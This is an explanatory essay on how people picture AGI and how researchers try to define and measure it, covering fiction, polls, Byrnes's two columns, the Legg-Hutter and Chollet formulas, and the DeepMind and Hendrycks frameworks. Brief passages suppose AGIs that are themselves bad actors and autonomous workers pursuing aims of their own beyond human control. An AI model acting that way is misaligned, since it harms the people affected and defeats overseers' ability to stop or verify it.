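Films and novels provide a more dramatic picture. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another. They hope for dominance over others but fear that the machines will rise up. Control links each hope to its fear. For example, a machine that does all the work gives leisure to the people who control it but makes everyone else redundant.

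People tend to mention a robot uprising first among their fears about AI, and the plot is older than computers. The word "robot" comes from a play in which robots rebel against humanity. Reviews in History, discussing a later book on AI narratives, quotes Dihal's argument that these stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" and aren't really about the technology. The robots in them have the motives of slaves. Someone who imagines AGI this way expects it to have a body, resent its masters and attack them openly, and expects people to regain control by fighting. They may give little thought to jobs, which would matter little during a war.

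The film image of a hostile AI can cause complacency as easily as panic. People who think a dangerous AI must hate us may feel reassured when they learn that language models have no childhood, no body and no obvious grudges. But a system that resents no one could still do harm while carrying out a task somebody gave it.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but points out that stories also let the public reason about whether such events are plausible. People can then dismiss unfounded fears and consider ones that at first sounded too far-fetched. That is a fair point about readers who work through how a novel's disaster happens, but it applies less well to someone who remembers only an image, such as the Terminator's red eyes.

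People may draw on stories about AI even when they are given a definition. The survey *Scary Robots* defined AI for members of the public as computer systems for tasks such as speech recognition and translation, then asked them about eight claims based on the hopes and fears Cave and Dihal had identified. One claim involved immortality, which is far beyond translation software, so respondents had to imagine the technology in between for themselves.

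### A machine that feels

In the Public First poll, many people said an AI would need emotions to be as smart as a human. To them, switching off an AGI might seem like killing it, and making it work might seem like slavery. They may also conclude that a machine without feelings can't want anything and so can't be a threat. But a machine can pursue a goal without wanting anything, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

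Pauketat and colleagues compared how people react to AI described as sentient (able to sense and feel) and AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself). In four experiments with 2,702 participants in total, they described an AI as one, the other, both, or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and think that AIs deserve moral consideration, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

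Participants who read that an AI was sentient also tended to assume that it was autonomous, and this inference was stronger than the reverse. So if a journalist asks whether a chatbot has feelings, readers may conclude that it can act independently, even though the article never discussed that. Fiction encourages the confusion. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, as the paper notes, one character's planet treats artificial lifeforms as sentient and also holds them responsible for what they do.

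The effects on policy views were weaker. Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening but didn't change which regulations people supported, and the results for sentience were inconsistent. But an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research. It is therefore unclear how much changing people's picture of AI changes what they want governments to do.

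### A new colleague

A human employee is the picture closest to what companies describe. Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist who teaches AI to large online audiences, says the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Polls suggest the public's ideas are more varied, but anyone who has read a definition based on jobs would naturally picture an employee.

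Someone who pictures advanced AI as an employee expects familiar problems. The AI might make mistakes, leak secrets or cheat, and its manager would supervise it and dismiss it if necessary. It would take one person's job, or perhaps a few people's. Picturing an employee is more useful than picturing a calculator, because employees plan, learn and act without being asked at every step.

A manager who pictures advanced AI as a digital colleague may underestimate how fast it could spread and overestimate how evenly skilled it will be. An excellent bookkeeper is one person working limited hours, but a firm could run a thousand copies of an equally good AI system overnight if it could afford the computing power. People also assume that someone who writes a good legal brief can count its pages, whereas AI has tended to have jagged capabilities, far exceeding humans at some tasks and failing at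 others that humans find easy.

### What a label can do

If people fill gaps with whatever a word suggests, changing the word should change their answers. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, mostly with British participants (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021). In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no description of a particular system, and then rated whatever the term meant to them.

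The terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18% in how capable it seemed and 14% in how controllable it seemed. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more human-like than most of the other terms. It also sounded less controllable than "robot", which is surprising if films are the main influence.

Langer and colleagues asked people whether the technology would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the technology made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suggest that the comparison led people to lump all the terms together as "not a human".

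In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. In one version, a system told a factory worker called Chris which machine part to check. In the other, it judged Chris's performance at a call centre from recordings of his calls. Within each version, some participants read about a human manager instead, and for the rest only the system's name varied. Depending on the name, average fairness ratings ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale for the call centre, but only from 5.56 to 5.91 for the factory.

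The name "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for judging Chris and the least favourable for assigning his work. In the factory version, people trusted an "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager, but the difference for a "computer program" was not significant. Two researchers who used different names for the same system could therefore reach conflicting conclusions about whether people trust machines to assign work.

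The system's task still mattered more than its name, and the researchers expect labels to matter less once people know how a system works and how well it performs. Neither experiment tested "AGI" or "superintelligence". But the results give some reason to expect that the US government's new term, "super intelligence", will change people's first impressions of ordinary software, at least where officials don't explain what the software does.

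### Steven Byrnes's two columns

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to replace the common picture of AI. In March 2024 he published *Artificial General Intelligence* (Byrnes, 2024), a short Q&A for a broad audience, with a diagram comparing AI as most people think of it with the future AGI he worries about. His revised version, *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, describes six contrasts between the two.

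| | AI as most people think of it today | The future AGI that concerns Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new tasks | Developers do more research, gather more data and make a new, better AI | Developers make one design, and copies of it teach themselves every job in the economy |
| Role | A tool that humans use | An agent, or team of agents, that makes plans, takes initiative and invents new science |
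| Effect on the world | GDP and unemployment change by some percentage; work, school, media and politics change too | A new intelligent species eventually far outnumbers humans and thinks much faster |
| Technology | Today's language models and somewhat better ones | Disputed: later language models, or a different kind of AI entirely |
| Dangers | Bad actors, inequality, the spread of destructive technologies | The same, plus AGIs that are themselves bad actors |
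| Reliability and common sense | Generally part of the solution | Possibly part of the problem |

The first row contains Byrnes's main idea. He says that teaching an AI to drive a car takes dozens of experts several years, while an ordinary person needs only some practice, with much the same brain that people had 100,000 years ago. He therefore looks for generality in what a system can learn after its developers have finished with it, rather than in how many tasks it can already do. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject could still fail this test.

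He explains the last row by comparing AGI to mobsters. If mobsters are trying to kill you, you are better off if they all have dementia. Likewise, an AGI that is trying to do something harmful is more dangerous if it is more competent. The key issue is then alignment, meaning whether the system is trying to do what people want.

The 2024 version answers people who picture only the first column:

- **GPT-4 can't do any of this.** Byrnes agrees, and says that is why he wrote "future". He makes no claim there about how soon such systems will arrive.
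- **Nobody wants AI like that.** He asks readers to imagine giving an AI some money and telling it to found a company, which it does as well as the best human chief executive working remotely. Its owner could run millions of copies at $0.10 an hour each. He thinks plenty of people would want that, and adds that companies are already trying to build it.
- **We'll have plenty of warning.** He asks what the warning would look like, how many years would follow it, and who "we" are. People have known about climate change for a long time and still emit carbon dioxide.
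- **It sounds like science fiction.** So did heavier-than-air flight in 1800. Human brains can invent science and pilot robots after little practice, and they don't work by magic, so he considers it almost certain that algorithms on silicon chips could do the same.
- **So what?** He expects the transition to matter much more than the internet or the industrial revolution. What laws or research it calls for is a separate question, and he doesn't find the answers obvious.

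The argument from the brain is good evidence that such machines are possible. It doesn't show that anyone will build one soon, or that today's methods will produce one. Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI will be needed, though he says it could arrive as early as the 2030s. One commenter on the revised version was more doubtful, because the research would have to combine neuroscience, psychology and machine learning, and few academics have training in all three.

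A commenter on *Artificial General Intelligence* objected that the two columns weren't a meaningful division. The commenter argued that a language model given a longer memory, a robot body and better reasoning would gradually come to look like a new intelligent species, with no particular day on which it stopped being a tool and became an agent. Byrnes replied that the commenter wasn't the intended audience. He said that a random ChatGPT user asked to describe a world with something "like ChatGPT but better" would describe a world much like today's, with fewer made-up facts and better essays.

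The commenter and Byrnes could both be right, because the commenter was talking about how the technology will develop and Byrnes about what people imagine. Even if the technology moves smoothly from one column to the other, it helps to tell people that the second column exists. But Byrnes's reply is a guess about the public, and the polls only partly support it, since people do seem to expect a much more capable AI when a pollster describes one to them.

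The objection also reveals a weakness in the second column. It groups properties that need not occur together, so a reader who accepts the whole column replaces one fixed picture of advanced AI with another. A system might work without supervision but never invent any science, or learn new jobs quickly while its owners run only a few copies.

Another commenter thought the imaginary questioner was a caricature, so Byrnes rewrote the questions, changing "That will never happen because nobody wants AIs that are like that" to a question about whether there is demand for such AIs. Someone else defended the bluntness of the original, saying that people do dismiss the idea because it sounds like science fiction. A reader of the revised version thought AGI's defining feature was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better. Byrnes replied that he meant the kind of learning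 a new employee does over a few months on the job, which isn't recursive self-improvement.

### "AGI will put most people out of work"

Suppose Ben says that AGI will put most people out of work, and Anna says it won't. Anna pictures a better chatbot, which drafts and advises but needs someone to ask the questions and act on the answers. Ben pictures an autonomous remote worker that learns a firm's software, works unsupervised for weeks, and can be copied as often as its owner likes.

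Anna argues that if a chatbot lets accountants do twice as much, accounting will get cheaper and clients will ask for more of it. Ben answers that no firm will pay an accountant's salary when it can run a copy of an AI that does the same job for $0.10 an hour. At that price, which comes from Byrnes's example, a working year of 2,000 hours costs about $200. Each finds the other's point irrelevant. Anna suspects that Ben gets his ideas about AI from films, while Ben suspects that she hasn't been following the news.

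Two people who disagree about whether AGI would put most people out of work can find the source of their disagreement by dropping the word "AGI" and asking about each system separately. They might agree that a chatbot that depends on a human user would not, and that cheap, autonomous remote workers would. If so, they disagreed only about which system to call AGI, and no employment figures could settle that.

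But Anna might still say no to the second question. A remote worker can't nurse a patient or mend a boiler. Customers might pay extra for a human, and governments might tax the copies or ban them from some professions. Ben might reply that robots will soon do the physical work, and that copies will also take any new jobs that appear. Evidence can help with this disagreement because it is factual. They could look at how much paid work is done at a screen, and what happens to wages in the first occupations where firms use autonomous systems. They would also need to agree on whether "out of work" means losing one's present job or being unable to find any job.

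A third question is whether anyone will build Ben's remote worker, and by when. Anna may have pictured a chatbot because she thinks that is all the companies will manage. In that case, her picture is partly a forecast, and agreeing on a definition will make their disagreement explicit but won't resolve it.

The same word can also hide a disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben both sign a petition saying that AGI must remain under human control. Anna means that a person should check a chatbot's answers before anyone relies on them. Ben means that people must be able to stop millions of autonomous workers that might have aims of their own. Their disagreement appears only when the government offers money to make AI more competent and reliable. Anna welcomes the money because her chatbot will make fewer mistakes. Ben objects because nobody yet knows how to verify what the autonomous workers are trying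 to do, and the money will make them better at doing it.

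## Why is general intelligence so hard to define?

Anna and Ben could clear up part of their quarrel by describing the systems they had in mind instead of saying "AGI". A definition that works for everybody is harder to find, because experts don't agree on what intelligence is in people. In 1986 the psychologists Sternberg and Detterman reported that two dozen prominent colleagues had each defined intelligence somewhat differently. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, describes their finding in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and offers his own definition.

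### The choices behind a definition

A definition of intelligence can be based on what a system can do now or on what it can learn. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child picks up new things quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid, so the answer depends on whether you care more about learning or current ability. AI researchers have split in the same way. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and a chess computer meets that definition. It doesn't meet a rival definition, based on the views of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, which requires machines to do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

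Someone also has to choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that if a definition leaves the tasks open, whoever claims to have built AGI can pick the ones their system does well. If the tasks include physical work such as plumbing, the system needs a body that can do it. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that success at any task, physical or not, depends on the hardware and the surroundings as well as the software, so it makes little sense to call a program intelligent by itself.

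Most of the companies' definitions are also vague about what an AI system should be compared with. A definition could set an absolute standard instead of comparing the system with humans.

Reliability matters because an average can hide bad failures. An AI bookkeeper that handled 95 of every 100 invoices correctly and paid the other five to the wrong supplier would have a high average, but no firm would let it manage the accounts unsupervised. Chollet uses average performance in his mathematics, though he notes that the median or the minimum would also work. The minimum would give the bookkeeper a much lower score.

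Definitions also differ on whether efficiency matters. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in some expert surveys, requires machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a machine that did a lawyer's work equally well but at ten times the fee wouldn't count. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

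Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether autonomy is essential or irrelevant. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) collects several definitions, one of which says that a truly general AI must identify and refine its own goals without human help. A system that waits for instructions would fail that test, however well it carried them out. Aguilera Briones accepts either requiring autonomy or ruling it out, as long as the definition is explicit. If a definition doesn't address autonomy, a judge can't tell whether good answers to a person's prompts are enough.

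Some definitions based on jobs allow a collection of systems to qualify as AGI. A firm might then replace its whole accounts department with forty narrow programs and claim to have AGI, although none of them could do anything outside its own task. If collections count, companies, markets and science as an institution might have to count too. Chollet observes that these all achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances, yet people don't call them intelligent, because they don't resemble us enough.

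The last choice is whether a definition should require consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding, consciousness and emotion matter to their definition only if they measurably affect what the system achieves. They don't deny that such things exist. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) takes a position in between, arguing that theories about the function of consciousness imply particular mental abilities, which a machine might need to be generally intelligent.

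That makes nine choices, counting physical work, reliability, cost and autonomy separately. Even with only two options for each, there would be 512 possible definitions.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to a person, a dog or any machine. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

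In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. With a little ingenuity, almost any puzzle, job or exam can take this form.

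The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is one environment. **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
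- **V** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- **2 to the power of −K(μ)** is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.
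- **Σ** means that the weighted rewards from all the environments are added together.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection matters because a different set of weights could rank agents differently, and the weights can't all be equal when there are infinitely many environments.

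The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learning program, which only records what it did after each observation and what reward followed, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, scores highest, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter are unsure how humans would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

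Nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a real AI system, because that would require adding up results from infinitely many environments and finding K for each one. To be certain that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest running the agent in a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. Four years later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical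 test "is not straightforward".

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in or, in the formal version, on the choice of "reference machine". A program can be converted from one language to another by adding a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language changes K by a limited number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million. If someone designed a language with a very short command meaning "chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue might outrank the crude learner.

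Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems if the machine is simple, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution. Bennett is more critical, citing a result that the right choice of machine can make any software agent count as optimal. If so, a formula intended to be free of human bias still depends on somebody choosing a machine, with no rule in the formula for how to choose it.

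### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet thinks that measuring performance is a mistake, because developers can raise it by building the answers into a system, or by giving it so much practice that it hardly ever meets anything new. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

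He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two people start with the same knowledge and one needs 50 games to reach a certain standard at chess while the other needs 500, the first is the more intelligent learner, even though they now play equally well. In simpler notation than Chollet's own, the full definition is

$$I(S) = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega\,\theta \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{G}{P+E}\,\right]$$

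- **S** is the system and **I(S)** is its intelligence. **T** is one task from the scope, the set of tasks that someone has decided to judge the system on. **Avg** averages over them.
- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω** is how much value we place on solving it.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to the required level. **p(C)** is the probability of that course, and **Σ** adds up all such courses. Training that fails adds nothing, so a system that learns only some of the time loses marks.
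- **G** is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It measures how far the shortest program that solves the task differs from the shortest one that would have done perfectly in training, after allowing for what the system contained at the start. If repeating what worked in training is enough, it is 0.
- **P** stands for priors, also from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
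- **E** is experience, the amount of relevant and new information that the system received during training, measured against the length of the solution.

Suppose two systems learn the same task, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs 1.0 of experience, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent on this task, though both end up with the same skill.

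The formula has to account for prior knowledge because a developer could otherwise make a system look like a fast learner by giving it most of the answer in advance. People have prior knowledge too. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. His benchmark, ARC, consists of unfamiliar puzzles on coloured grids, meant to require only these assumptions so that neither people nor machines benefit from what they have studied.

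Chollet's formula has some of the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. It measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate those exactly either. Bennett objects to both formulas on the same grounds. Chollet acknowledges that the scope and the values are subjective, and he claims that his definition is useful rather than the only correct one.

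In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker thinks efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but that the everyday idea includes more. Employers' priorities support this view, since a firm that needs its tax return done doesn't care whether its accountant studied for three years or ten.

### How the two definitions rank the same machines

The two definitions differ on how to judge a machine that philosophers imagined to expose flaws in tests of intelligence. They can seem similar because both give Deep Blue a low score.

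A table of precomputed answers could be large enough to list a good move for every situation in a vast range of games, including all the games that carry much weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. A learner might start with no stored moves but pick up any of these games in ten minutes and then play almost as well as the table. The formula would rank the table higher because the table collects rewards from its first move, while the learner is still finding out the rules. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result and say that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent is clever or absurdly inefficient inside.

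Chollet's formula reverses the order and ranks the learner above the table. The table contained the solutions before it started, so its priors are close to 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, which makes its score close to 0. In his view, the intelligence belongs to whoever worked out the answers, and the table is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. The learner scores well because it turned very little information into a lot of skill.

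No experiment could show which ranking is correct, because the two sides agree about everything the machines do. You would choose the table to run a power station next week if it covered everything that could go wrong, but you would choose the learner if you expected surprises.

The same disagreement explains why AI enthusiasts often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Each time a machine masters something, they say, the critics decide that it never required intelligence. Chollet answers that the critics are partly right. A person needs a general ability to learn to play chess well, so chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, but a machine may have acquired the skill without that ability.

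### Is human intelligence general?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, not general. If he is right, "human-level general intelligence" describes something that humans don't have.

Chollet makes the same argument in detail. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is remarkable for an animal that evolved on the savanna, but would die at once on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. People solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions and less well in three, and can barely solve them in four.

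The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a mind that is good at every conceivable problem, but AI companies don't need to build one. It shows that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no method could be better in general. Legg and Hutter reply that their formula, unlike the theorem, doesn't give every problem equal weight. Chollet also notes that the problems our universe presents aren't a random selection.

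LeCun's objection is therefore a good one against the word "general" in an absolute sense, but a much weaker one against the goal. A developer can still aim for a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, and Chollet recommends doing so. He thinks any measure of intelligence has to specify the range of tasks it covers, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can sensibly use at present. This choice gives no credit for abilities that people neither have nor value. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that limitation, and Chollet explicitly disagrees with them.

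### Jagged capabilities

In people, mental abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably also do better than average on a test of spatial reasoning. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. Because of this pattern, an employer can learn a good deal about an applicant from a few tests, and for people, the choice of how to define general intelligence often makes little practical difference.

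The pattern needn't hold for machines. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with separate programs for number series, patterns of shapes and verbal analogies. It might achieve a respectable IQ but be "next to useless" at anything else. Language models are far broader, but their abilities are still uneven. A 2025 study cited by Aguilera Briones compared AI models with a well-educated adult and found them strong on tasks that depended on knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories.

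Suppose an educated adult scores 100 on every ability, and an AI system scores 300 for factual knowledge, 150 for writing, 110 for arithmetic and 20 for remembering what a colleague said last week. The system's average is 145, and it beats the adult at three abilities out of four. It is AGI if the definition requires better-than-human performance on average, or at most things, but not if it requires human performance at everything. If progress had been smooth, the scores might have been 97, 99, 101 and 103. A small improvement would have carried the system past all three definitions at about the same time, and few people would have argued about them. With jagged progress, AI systems could meet the first definition years before they meet the last.

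Aguilera Briones examines the claim that AI models are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025, he judges the claim against different kinds of definition and shows how widely the verdicts can differ.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | AGI, if people accept that the tasks are broad enough |
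| Ability to replace human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a graded scale | A first rung, below what most people mean by AGI |
| A full profile of human mental abilities | Not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not AGI |

The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Under the fourth kind of definition, an AI has to match that adult across the whole range of mental abilities, but the claim compares them only on selected tasks.

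Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he says others still need to test his method. Newer models might also get different verdicts. But the basic finding doesn't depend on his scoring, since any sufficiently uneven system will satisfy some of these definitions long before others.

### Contested or merely vague?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested". People who understand these concepts keep disagreeing about how to apply them, because the concepts both describe and evaluate. Democracy is a standard example. Two people can know all the facts about a country's elections and still disagree about whether the country is democratic, because one cares most about fair voting and the other about whether the poor have any influence.

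Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. Calling something intelligent is partly praise. The concept has many parts, which people rank differently, and new cases can change it. People who use the term in competing ways also know that others dispute it, and take advantage of that. He predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do won't be enough to end the argument.

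He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular the condition that the rivals recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about. AGI probably doesn't meet that one, because no AI system is accepted as an example and even the most obvious candidate, the human mind, is disputed. LeCun denies that the human mind is general, and Legg and Hutter aren't sure it would score very well on their measure of intelligence.

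A sceptic could reply that "AGI" is merely vague, as "tall" and "adult" are. Nobody knows exactly when a child becomes an adult, so legislators set an age, often 18. Researchers could likewise pick a score and call any system that scores above it AGI.

This works for adulthood because everyone agrees to measure age, and only the cut-off is arbitrary. The problem with "AGI" is worse than vagueness, because people disagree about what to measure. Reward across environments, efficiency in learning and the share of jobs a system could do are different quantities, and choosing a cut-off for one doesn't set a cut-off for the others.

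Still, a stipulated definition can settle what to measure as well as where to draw the line. Astronomers did this in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such a replacement an explication, and said it should stay close to the old concept while being more exact, more fruitful and as simple as possible. Under Bennett's explication, a system counts as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Someone would still have to work out how to test for that, but readers of his survey know roughly what he means.

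Astronomers have an international union whose decisions on definitions most of them accept. AI has no equivalent, and companies, investors and regulators stand to gain from different verdicts on what counts as AGI. They can also have good reasons to want different definitions. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger safety measures early should tolerate some false alarms, while one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived should not. A stipulated definition can therefore work within a study, or between people who have agreed to a bet, but it won't stop others from using the term in their own way.

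But Gallie's idea may be too pessimistic in the long run. Two decades of argument don't show that people will never agree. Suppose a single system learned faster than any person, did every kind of job, including physical work, better and more cheaply than the best humans, and needed no supervision. Almost every definition would count it as AGI, and most of the remaining objections would come from people who think AGI requires consciousness.

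## Can AGI be measured with a score?

A definition of AGI can be useful even if not everyone agrees on it, as long as it specifies exactly what to measure. Two groups have tried to write one detailed enough to grade real systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind sort systems into levels, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, gives each system a percentage.

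### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues grade a system on generality (the range of tasks it can handle) and performance (how well it does them compared with people). By September 2025, when they updated the framework, they had renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | General example |
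|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
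| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 out of every 100 people in the comparison group. From Level 2 upwards, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This defines the comparison group more clearly than any of the companies' slogans do, but someone still has to decide how much training makes a person skilled.

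A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore placed the chatbots at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". The 2025 update still lists no public system at Level 2, and Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats this as a judgment of more recent AI. But the update kept the 2023 examples and didn't grade any newer model by name, so it is weak evidence about what systems could do by 2025.

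Morris and colleagues think that Level 2 best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Level 4. They leave out physical tasks but require metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They grade what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, so a law against AI doctors would not lower a system's level. Autonomy has a separate scale, from tool to independent agent, because the owner of a very capable system may choose to keep it under close control.

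Nobody can yet work out a system's level exactly, because the framework has no test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, how many a system must pass, and whether any should be compulsory. They expect the required pass rate to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They would like a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Until one exists, it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than that it has reached it, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Fletcher and Khan think the framework's central unsolved problem is how to choose the tasks.

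### Ten abilities from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence to break down these abilities and choose their tasks.

The theory rests on more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people did well. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and each of these covers several narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

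*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues started from the theory's 16 broad abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and defined ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
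|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps she is buying are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
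| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
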